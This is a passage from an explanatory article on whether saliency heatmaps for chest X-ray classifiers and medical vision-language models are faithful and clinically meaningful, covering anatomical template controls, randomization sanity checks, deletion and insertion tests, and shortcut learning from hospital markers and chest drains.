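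The DenseNet's hit rate was 48.7% at the training hospital and 32.7% in Hanoi, where the reference used boxes and the mix of findings was different. The hit rate was 96% for an enlarged heart at the training hospital and 5% for pleural thickening, a thin rim along the edge of the lung, in Hanoi.

### What a fixed template would score

A hit rate of 96% for cardiomegaly is less impressive than it sounds, because the heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal film. Someone who marked that spot without looking at the radiograph would also do very well. The CheXlocalize team listed this as a limitation of their study, noting that effusions and enlarged hearts appear in similar positions across images, while lesions and opacities can be almost anywhere.

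The remedy is an anatomical-average control. Take $N$ annotated radiographs with finding $c$, bring them to the same size, and let $B_n(u,v)$ be 1 inside the annotation on radiograph $n$ and 0 outside. The template is their average:

$$T_c(u,v)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}B_n(u,v)$$

Each pixel of $T_c$ is the share of patients whose finding covered that spot. The same map is then used for every new patient with the finding and scored as a heatmap would be.

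Suppose the template's brightest pixel lies inside 80 of 100 effusion annotations. Its hit rate on similar patients will be about 0.80, so a classifier's heatmap that scores 0.75 gives no evidence of using anything beyond the usual location of effusions. For nodules, the best pixel might lie inside only 5 of 100 annotations, so a heatmap that scores 0.40 must be using the individual image. Ranking the two heatmaps by raw hit rate would wrongly put the effusion heatmap first.

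However, a tie with the template doesn't prove that a model ignores the image. When the fluid is at the base of the lung, where it usually is, a model that detected it and a model that assumed the usual location would highlight the same spot. Only cases where the finding is somewhere unusual can distinguish the two.

Shuffling the annotations is a similar control that takes less work. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, scored heatmaps on 643 CheXlocalize findings before and after shuffling the outlines, apparently by pairing each heatmap with the outline from another case. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 37.5%, and shuffling lowered it only to 25%. The difference was highly significant, so the heatmaps did depend on the individual patient to some extent, but two-thirds of the hit rate required no link to the patient.

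They also tested several vision-language models, including three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model. No heatmap from these models had more than 22% of its heat inside the outline, which Sadanandan and Behzadan treat as a sign of failure. But the heatmap from the DenseNet, their example of a model that passes, had 21% there, so this percentage hardly distinguishes the DenseNet from the vision-language models.

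On 637 PadChest radiographs, the hot region of the base MedGemma model's heatmap covered an average of 3.7% of the radiologists' box, compared with 5.2% of a control box placed at random far from it.

### The Hyderabad audit

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad applied the template control to four vision-language models in a study accepted at the MICCAI 2026 conference. The models were MAIRA-2, which Microsoft built to write radiology reports and draw boxes around the findings; MedGemma-4B; the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5; and its medical version, LLaVA-Med-1.5. According to the Russian press report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, the team compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' annotations from three public datasets and an extra group of patients with pneumothorax.

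MAIRA-2 matched the annotations best, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. On typical cases, though, the models did no better than templates built from averaged annotations. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localization that came from the image itself only on atypical cases, where the finding was far from its usual position.

This result matters for interpreting average scores, because a model can reach a respectable average on a mostly typical test set by relying on anatomy alone. The few cases that could reveal this barely change the average. The result also shows that the two better models relied on more than anatomy. Neither press account gives the size of the differences, so it is hard to say how much better than a template these models were.

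The New Indian Express reports that in another experiment from the audit, localization got worse when the team removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That would fit the template result, since a diagnosis such as "effusion" already allows a good guess at the location.

Two radiologists then judged the heatmaps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, even though MAIRA-2 had the higher overlap score. The researchers think this is because MedGemma's maps are broader. A radiologist often wants to inspect the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends, so a broad map can be more useful than a tight one. With only two readers, the preference might not hold more widely, but it suggests that overlap is an imperfect measure even of plausibility,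 which is meant to capture how convincing a clinician finds an explanation.

### Asking a model for the location

Vision-language models can output the location of a finding directly, without a heatmap. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) drew a grid over each CheXlocalize radiograph and prompted three models to give the location as coordinates. They averaged the results over nine findings and compared them with those of radiologists and of a convolutional network trained for the task. The table lists their figures alongside those of Chapagai and colleagues.

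| What did the pointing | Gosai and colleagues | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Convolutional network | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | – | 38.1% |
| GPT-5, asked for coordinates | 49.7% | – |
| GPT-4, asked for coordinates | 39.1% | – |
| MedGemma, asked for coordinates | 17.7% | – |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Gosai and colleagues gave each finding equal weight, while Chapagai and colleagues pooled all 520, so common findings counted for more. That may be why the radiologists score differently in the two columns. The convolutional network scores far below the radiologists in both.

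The models' mistakes followed the template pattern. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position and poorly on those whose position varies. It also placed more of its answers in anatomically impossible spots, whereas GPT-5 mostly chose plausible regions even when it missed, so GPT-5 may have been better at anatomy without always finding the disease. MedGemma scored lowest on every finding but improved when the prompt included worked examples, so part of its low score may reflect trouble with the answer format.

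Coordinates are also a different kind of evidence from a heatmap, because the model produces them in answer to a separate question, while the software derives a heatmap from the calculation behind a score. A model could locate an effusion correctly when asked and still have reported it for some other reason.

### A radiologist grades the maps

A radiologist can also grade heatmaps directly, with no outline to compare them with. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026), in *Cross-modal triage network*, built a network that sorts radiographs into four levels of urgency. It takes the image and the referring doctor's note on why the patient needs the scan. The network uses the note to weight 64 patches of the image, and those weights, on an 8-by-8 grid, serve as the heatmap. A consultant radiologist graded 116 of these maps:

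| Grade | Meaning | Share of maps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Centred precisely on the disease | 44.8% |
| 4 | Covers the disease with slight spillover | 9.5% |
| 3 | Overlaps but is imprecise | 7.8% |
| 2 | Barely overlaps, mostly on the wrong region | 11.2% |
| 1 | Off target | 26.7% |

Grades 4 and 5 counted as clinically acceptable, and 54.3% of the heatmaps received one of them. Most of the off-target maps highlighted hardware such as pacemaker leads. Edema and effusion got the best average grades, 4.33 and 4.03, while pneumothorax and lung opacity got 3.00. Redrawing the maps in colours with stronger contrast didn't help, as only a third of the 12 redrawn cases were acceptable.

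The grades come from one person, so we don't know how much another radiologist would agree. Ghulam and colleagues describe the grader, Richa Mittal, as independent, but she is one of the paper's three authors. The network also produces only one map per radiograph, which feeds both the urgency score and all 14 findings. If a patient has both a pacemaker and an effusion, a map centred on the pacemaker counts as a failure for the effusion, even though the network may have been responding to the pacemaker, which is also on its list of findings.

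Ghulam and colleagues see a safety benefit in the bad maps, because a doctor who sees a pacemaker lead highlighted beside an urgent alert will know to distrust the alert. That seems right for the maps that look absurd, but a doctor gets no such warning from the 54% that look sensible, whatever the network based its alert on.

### How far radiologists agree with one another

All these scores treat the radiologists' marks as correct, but radiologists mark the same image differently. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset in which clinicians recorded their reasoning and marked the areas they attended to, reports a mean IoU of 0.60 between two annotators of the same image, over 56,248 pairs. A heatmap that scored 0.60 against one annotator would match that annotator's marks about as well as a second annotator's marks do.

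The average mostly reflects support devices, which have definite edges and account for 50,219 of the pairs, about nine in ten. Still, the medians for the diseases were close to the average, for example 0.637 for edema, 0.624 for effusion and 0.604 for pneumothorax. Agreement didn't increase with training. The median was 0.630 for doctors in their second year after medical school and 0.602 for senior staff.

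Annotators also had a median IoU of 0.619 on radiographs with no finding. They had no disease to agree about, so the overlap presumably came from the places that everyone checks. Some of the agreement about diseased films may have the same source, so human agreement needs a template control as much as heatmaps do.

Researchers have also recorded where radiologists look. Eye-tracking datasets such as EGD and REFLACX pair radiologists' gaze with what they were saying at the time, so researchers can make a separate gaze map for each remark. A gaze map is graded, like a heatmap, which avoids drawing a sharp edge around a hazy finding.

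Gaze is a rather messy reference, though. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as noisy, partly because the head moves, and available for only a few cases. They keep only the steady fixations, blur each one into a spot and discard the faintest parts, and each of these choices changes the final map. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a heatmap that marked the disease perfectly but skipped those areas would score badly against gaze.

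Liu and colleagues use radiologists' gaze to train a model rather than to evaluate one. They penalise the model during training when the image patches it links to a spoken remark differ from those the radiologist was looking at. This may well produce a better model, but because the model was trained to agree with gaze, researchers can no longer use that agreement as independent evidence that it learned to read X-rays.

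### What overlap leaves open

The CheXlocalize team gave three possible explanations for a low overlap score. The classifier may be using the wrong part of the image, and the heatmap may show this correctly. Or the classifier may be using the right part while the heatmap method misrepresents it, in which case a hospital could reject a sound classifier. Or both may be at fault. Overlap scores can't distinguish between these cases, so the team concluded that heatmaps shouldn't be used to judge whether a classifier uses the right part of the image.

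High scores are also ambiguous, as in the chest drain example, even with a template control. The outline of an enlarged heart can contain pacemaker leads, and a classifier might score cardiomegaly by detecting them. The leads move with the heart, so the heatmap would score higher than the template even when the heart is in an unusual position.

The decision may not even depend much on the image. Ghulam and colleagues also trained their triage network on the referral notes alone, and its agreement with the urgency labels was 0.940 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.934 with both the notes and the image, and 0.449 with the image alone. The notes often name the suspected disease. So even in the 52 maps that the radiologist graded as perfectly centred, the network may have highlighted the right spot on an image that had little effect on its decision.

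## Do heatmaps reflect what the model computes?

Overlap with a radiologist's outline can't show whether a heatmap reflects what the model computes, so researchers also run tests that don't need an outline. They scramble the network's weights and check that the heatmap changes, or they alter the radiograph and check whether the model's score changes as the heatmap implies.

### Scrambling the weights

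Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced the model randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. A trained network differs from an untrained one only in its weights, and with random weights it scores findings no better than chance. If the heatmap still looks the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned. For a simple score of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map. For deep networks and more elaborate methods, we have to test whether the map changes.

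In the usual version, called cascading, the software randomizes the layer nearest the output, makes a new heatmap, and repeats this one layer down at a time until no trained weights remain. Researchers compare each new map with the original, often using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passes if the similarity falls far enough. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a companion test, in which researchers train a second network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the properly trained one.

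Some heatmaps barely change when the model changes, because they partly reproduce the image itself. Several methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, which leaves the image's outlines visible whatever the gradient is. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a handwritten 3 remains visible in such a map even though the network was trained on random labels. On a radiograph, the ribs and diaphragm could remain visible in the same way, making the map look anatomically detailed.

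The test has two problems. First, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, the trained networks' maps looked clearly different from the random network's. Second, a map can change just because the gradients become noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may add this noise by making the network's output less smooth.

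### Four criteria on chest radiographs

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps for chest radiographs using randomization and three other criteria. (The journal version of October 2021 dropped "(Un)" from the title.) They used 10,675 radiographs with outlines of pneumothorax and 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. Most of the heatmaps came from InceptionV3, a convolutional network.

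They tested eight methods. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM were described earlier. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, and smooth integrated gradients does the same for integrated gradients. XRAI divides the image into regions and adds them one by one in order of attribution. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes gradients back to the pixels, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

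Each criterion had a fairly lenient baseline:

- **Localization**: the heatmap had to match the radiologists' marks better than the average of all the marks in the training and validation data, which is the fixed template from the previous section. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, with each pixel's heat treated as a score for lying inside the mark.
- **Randomization**: after full randomization, the new map had to be less similar to the original than the maps of two different radiographs typically are to each other.
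- **Repeatability**: maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 had to have an SSIM above 0.5.
- **Reproducibility**: maps from InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121 had to have an SSIM above 0.5.

In the table, the result for pneumothorax comes before the slash and the result for pneumonia after it.

| Method | Localization | Randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
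| Plain gradient | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smooth integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | pass / pass | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |
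| Guided backpropagation | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |

No method met all of Arun and colleagues' criteria. For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142 on localization, XRAI 0.224 and smooth integrated gradients 0.024, while a U-Net trained on the outlines themselves scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465, XRAI 0.519 and a trained detection network 0.596. Arun and colleagues also used the two networks trained to localize as a stricter baseline for every criterion except randomization. Only XRAI's repeatability for pneumonia exceeded this baseline.

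XRAI localized best and was the most repeatable method, yet it clearly failed the randomization test. For pneumothorax, the SSIM between its maps before and after the network's weights were randomized was 0.814, higher than the 0.643 between maps from two trained networks. This is probably because XRAI's regions follow the image, whatever the network computes. The weights did have some influence, since its maps localized better with trained weights than with random ones. The two smoothed methods did even worse, localizing pneumonia significantly better with random weights than with trained ones.

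Some of the passes and failures were close. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed randomization with an SSIM of 0.430, just below its threshold of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250, just above its threshold of 0.239. Both gaps are much smaller than the standard deviations, which were 0.106 and 0.046 respectively. Grad-CAM's pass for pneumonia was much more convincing, with an SSIM of 0.369 against a threshold of 0.542. Guided backpropagation passed only after every layer had been randomized.

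Only the randomization criterion directly tests faithfulness. A map that correctly shows the model relying on a chest tube would score worse on localization, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Repeatability is ambiguous too, because two networks that learned different features should produce different maps, while a fixed template would be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability still matters to a hospital that updates its software. In the study by Arun and colleagues, two InceptionV3 networks for pneumonia had almost the same AUROC (0.936 and 0.940), but the SSIM between their SmoothGrad maps was only 0.270. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that, on CheXpert images, the overlap between heatmaps and experts' marks varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

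Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate a finding. That is good advice, but the U-Net's outline doesn't explain a separate classifier's score.

A method that fails on chest X-rays may not fail on other images. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) studied musculoskeletal images and also found that no method met all four of their criteria. But XRAI and integrated gradients, which failed the randomization test on both chest datasets, were among the five methods that passed the sensitivity test on the musculoskeletal images.

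### Why passing randomization proves little

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues ran the randomization test on the Grad-CAM maps of their DenseNet and their vision transformer, and both networks passed. When they randomized the classification head, the final layer that turns features into scores, the average rank correlation between old and new maps fell to 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. After they randomized the last block too, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154, respectively.

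For the DenseNet, this result was almost guaranteed. Its Grad-CAM map is a sum of feature maps weighted by the head's weights, so randomizing those weights gives an unrelated sum. The test does confirm that the software uses the head's weights.

A map that fails the randomization test under fair conditions isn't showing what the network learned, but a map that passes can still be wrong. If a programming error turned every Grad-CAM map upside down, the maps would change as much as the correct ones when the weights were randomized, so they would pass with the same score. A cardiomegaly map mislabeled "effusion" would also pass. The test can show that a map depends on the weights, but not that it correctly represents their effect on the classifier's output.

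The transformer illustrates the gap, since its Grad-CAM maps passed even though they agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) found a related gap across 11 networks and three image datasets, two of which contain chest radiographs. Pretraining made heatmaps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve their localization.

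### Changing the score without changing the map

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the radiographs while keeping the network weights fixed. They tested seven saliency methods on 191,229 chest radiographs from CheXpert, using networks they had trained, and also examined a commercial prototype.

They built two sets of altered images. To test sensitivity, they searched for changes that would alter the prediction but leave the heatmap as it was. To test robustness, they searched for changes that would alter the heatmap but not the prediction. Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the prediction $p$ and the heatmap $S$ had moved, using a distance $D$ called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and correlated the two:

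$$\mathrm{PSC}=\operatorname{corr}\big(D(p,p'),\ D(S,S')\big)$$

If heatmaps followed predictions closely, the prediction-saliency correlation would be near 1, but the highest value for any method was 0.25 on the sensitivity test and 0.12 on the robustness test. Altering the images lowered the commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of radiographs, and their accuracy at spotting the altered images was below 44.8%.

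An unchanged heatmap isn't always wrong, though. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the same for every image, however much the score changes. Grad-CAM can also stay the same when the score changes, as in the earlier 2-by-2 example, because it drops evidence against the finding. Both maps follow their formulas correctly, so an unchanged heatmap doesn't mean the score is unchanged.

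Zhang and colleagues also deliberately searched for images whose heatmaps and predictions don't correspond, so a low correlation partly reflects that search. It shows that image changes a radiologist would probably miss can break the correspondence between a heatmap and a prediction, but not how often this happens with ordinary radiographs.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests the ranking that a heatmap implies. The software hides the hottest pixels first, then the next hottest, and runs the classifier after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should collapse early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and the score should recover early. The result of each test is the area under the curve (AUC) of the score. With $K$ equal steps and a score of $y_k$ after step $k$,

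$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}$$

A low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC are good. Suppose a heatmap divides a radiograph with an effusion into four regions and ranks them, and the classifier gives these scores:

| Regions hidden or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score during deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score during insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

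The deletion AUC is (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.375, and the insertion AUC is (0.35 + 0.70 + 0.825 + 0.875)/4 = 0.688. Researchers often subtract the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). The difference here is 0.313.

Reversing the ranking puts the least important region first. If both tests hide pixels in the same way, deletion in the reversed order passes through the same partial images as insertion in the original order, so the two AUCs swap and their difference becomes −0.313. Because every ranking and its reverse have opposite differences, random rankings average exactly zero. This gives the difference a natural baseline, which neither the deletion nor the insertion AUC has by itself.

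AUCs from different classifiers are harder to compare because a classifier whose score starts at 0.95 has more area under its curve than one whose score starts at 0.60. For this reason, *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, which tests maps of retinal photographs, also reports the deletion drop, which is the original score minus the deletion AUC. In the example, the drop is 0.90 − 0.375 = 0.525.

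Sanadanandan and Behzadan ran the insertion test on a chest radiograph DenseNet in 2026. Grad-CAM's insertion AUC was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random map. The difference of 0.024 was highly significant, so the ranking carried some information. But the difference was very small, and a reader who saw the 0.690 without the random baseline would think the map was much better. Sanadanandan and Behzadan present the difference as a real effect, even though they describe differences no larger than this in vision-language models as small.

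### Radiographs with holes in them

The main objection to deletion tests is that a half-hidden radiograph looks unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The score may drop because the evidence the classifier used is hidden, or because the unfamiliar image disrupts the classifier. A map that ranked pixels by how badly their removal disrupts the classifier would do very well on the test without locating any sign of disease. A correct map could also fail if the grey fill itself raises the score.

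The ranking of heatmap methods in a deletion test can depend on what replaces the removed regions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared several replacements on breast MRI. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of rollout always had the best deletion results, but their order depended on the replacement. The paper settled on attention masking, in which a transformer ignores the removed patches, so no replacement is needed. An ordinary convolutional network can't do this because it needs a value for every pixel.

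Researchers have several other replies to the objection:

- **Use several fills.** *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. This makes the result less dependent on one choice, but an average can hide a disagreement between the fills.
- **Blur instead of blanking.** A blurred patch keeps the local brightness, so it looks less like a new opacity. When Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the radiologists' boxes from one vision-language model, the effect on its answers grew from 0.568 with grey to 0.692 with blur, so the grey patches hadn't created it. Blurring does leave large shapes behind, and a big effusion may survive it.
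- **Inpaint the region.** A generative model can replace the region with plausible healthy tissue, which keeps the radiograph realistic. The result then depends on the generative model, which may alter more than the finding or draw in something new.
- **Retrain after removal.** Researchers remove the hottest pixels from every training image, train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. The new network has seen images with holes, so they no longer surprise it.
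- **Compare with random masks.** Removing the same number of random pixels also makes the image strange, so researchers look at the extra effect of following the heatmap.

Retraining deals with the objection most directly, but it tests a new network rather than the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original classifier detected pneumothorax by the chest drain, and the heatmap correctly marked the drain. With the drains removed from the images, a new network may learn to find the edge of the collapsed lung and do just as well. The heatmap would then fail the test even though it was right about the original network. The removed regions can also reveal the label. If they are always drain-shaped in patients with a pneumothorax, the new network can learn to recognize that shape.

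Random masks take little computation and are probably the minimum control that any study should report. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, which covered brain MRI and chest radiographs of COVID-19, found that random masks sometimes outperformed established methods on a measure that restores parts of the image. The control isn't perfectly fair, because removing random pixels damages the film's texture everywhere, while a heatmap removes one solid patch. Another patient's heatmap would be a closer match because it also removes a solid patch.

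*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduced MedGround-Bench, a benchmark that combines image editing with radiologists' boxes. The benchmark keeps only cases in which editing the boxed region showed that the region drove the model's prediction, so a heatmap's overlap with the box is evidence of faithfulness as well as plausibility. It covers vision-language models, but the same construction could work for classifiers.

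*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion AUC shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the score along that particular sequence of images. Even with a perfect fill, the network may reach the same score from a partial image by a different internal route than it uses for the full image, which the paper calls pathway rerouting.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

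The DenseNet's heatmaps, like the transformer's, varied with the explanation method. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest. On this measure, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated fairly well for the DenseNet (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME correlated more weakly with both (0.06 to 0.45). Agreement on this measure may overstate how similar the maps are, because the measure summarizes each map instead of comparing individual pixels. Two maps could score the same while highlighting opposite lungs.

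*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of heart tracings, reasonably concludes that if methods give different results for the same network and recordings, they can't all reflect what the network computes equally well. But the disagreement doesn't show which method is at fault.

Heatmaps can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the earlier case, there is fluid on both sides, and the classifier outputs 1 if it detects fluid on either side and 0 otherwise. Occluding one side at a time gives each side a score of 0, because the output stays at 1. The Shapley value averages each side's contribution over both orders in which the sides could be added. The left side contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5, and so does the right. The scores differ because occlusion measures how the output changes when one side is removed, while the Shapley value divides the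 credit for the output between the two sides.

A heatmap can therefore be interpreted only alongside the method that produced it, and "the model looked here" is too loose a summary for any method. A doctor usually sees one map, made with a method the developer chose. If the developer chose that method because its maps best matched radiologists' outlines, the choice favoured maps that look plausible, whether or not they reflect what the model computes. Agreement between methods is only weak reassurance, because many of them rely on the same calculations, as CAM and Grad-CAM do on a DenseNet.

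A classifier can also be designed so that it doesn't need after-the-fact maps. *MedicalPatchNet* scores patches of the radiograph separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is part of the prediction. Its AUROC averaged 0.902 over the 14 CheXpert findings, slightly below the 0.911 of a standard network. On the ten findings in CheXlocalize, the two were almost level, at 0.907 for *MedicalPatchNet* and 0.908 for the standard network.

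## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

Even an unreliable heatmap can help a developer decide what to test. Two well-known investigations of shortcuts used heatmaps, but most of their evidence came from other experiments.

### Hospital markers and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a DenseNet-121 on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The model's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

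The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, the two training hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. At those rates, nearly three-quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUROC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network that recognizes the hospital can rank these pairs correctly without detecting any disease. Within a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, the same model's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

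Zech and colleagues then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but only after the team subtracted each map's average. In the unadjusted maps, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH radiograph with at least 95% certainty, so erasing the token would have left many other clues. Because the maps explain the hospital network rather than the pneumonia classifier, they show that these clues were available to the classifier but not whether it used them.

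Better evidence came from changing the training data. The team built five training cohorts with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but divided the cases differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
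| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this gain disappeared on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two columns is hard to explain without the shortcut.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an even more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) imitated published COVID-19 classifiers, many of which had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Their first dataset combined 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. In their second dataset, the positive and negative radiographs came from the same region of Spain. Classifiers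 trained on the two datasets had internal AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995, which fell to 0.76 and 0.70 when each was tested on the other dataset.

The team made heatmaps with expected gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, or the edges of the image. The team also trained an image generator to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The generator changed the whiteness of the lungs, much as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. It learned differences between the two sets of images whether or not the classifiers used them, but the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they were responding to at least some of the changes.

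DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between images. In one example, a marker from a positive image raised a negative image's logit from −13.86 to −0.01, which increased the score from about one in a million to 0.50. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The reverse swap lowered a positive image's logit from 10.00 to 4.37, but the score was still 0.99, so the marker was not the classifier's only evidence.

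DeGrave and colleagues used the heatmaps to decide what to test, then used the swaps to prove that the model relied on shortcuts. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. But the markers and arrows were unusually easy to notice because they were separate objects outside the lungs.

### When a shortcut has no place of its own

Reliance on chest drains is harder to detect from a heatmap, because a drain lies in the same part of the chest as the pneumothorax it treats. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, the network described in its heatmap caption as detecting the abnormal lung. A radiologist found the problem without a heatmap, by looking through the classifier's mistakes and noticing that many of the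 missed pneumothoraces had no drain.

The radiologist then labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and 80% did. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated, so it overstates how well the classifier detects untreated pneumothoraces, which can be life-threatening.

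These numbers alone don't prove that the classifier used the drain, since pneumothoraces without drains may be smaller and harder for anyone to see. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to radiographs with drains across datasets, in men and women, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Pneumothorax size can't explain the higher scores in patients who didn't have one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a study of an image-text model, notes that other researchers have found the same pattern in CheXpert and ChestX-ray14.

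Some signals have no particular location. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks that predicted patients' recorded race with high accuracy from medical images, including chest radiographs. Their performance persisted across different regions of the anatomy and levels of image detail. This shows that a disease classifier could use information about race, though not that any particular classifier does. A heatmap would be a poor way to check, because after the usual rescaling, even a signal spread over the whole radiograph would produce a bright patch somewhere, and a reader might then invent a reason for it.

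Zech and colleagues came across another signal of this kind. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency radiographs from its inpatient ones with 100% accuracy. Only after looking through the images did the team realize that the hospital stored the emergency ones with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. (They also had distinctive text on them.)

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that researchers need methods that can find shortcuts even when people can't see the signal. The layer a method examines may also matter. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, earlier research found a uniform-noise shortcut in a network's early layers and a red-square shortcut in the later ones. Grad-CAM usually uses the last feature maps, so it may be better suited to finding the square than the noise.

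### Planting a shortcut

In real data, nobody knows for certain which shortcuts a classifier has learned. Researchers therefore plant one and check whether an explanation reveals it.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added three types of artifact to CheXpert radiographs of patients with cardiomegaly: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted edge that blocked out part of the bottom of the image. For each type, they trained classifiers with the artifact on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and none of the negative ones. The test images had the same pattern, so relying on the artifact raised the AUROC, which was almost 1 when all the positive images had the artifact.

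They scored the explanations only on images where adding the artifact changed the predicted class, which meant that the classifier really was using it. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the artifact covers and $T$ is the hottest tenth of the heatmap, the confounder sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|}$$

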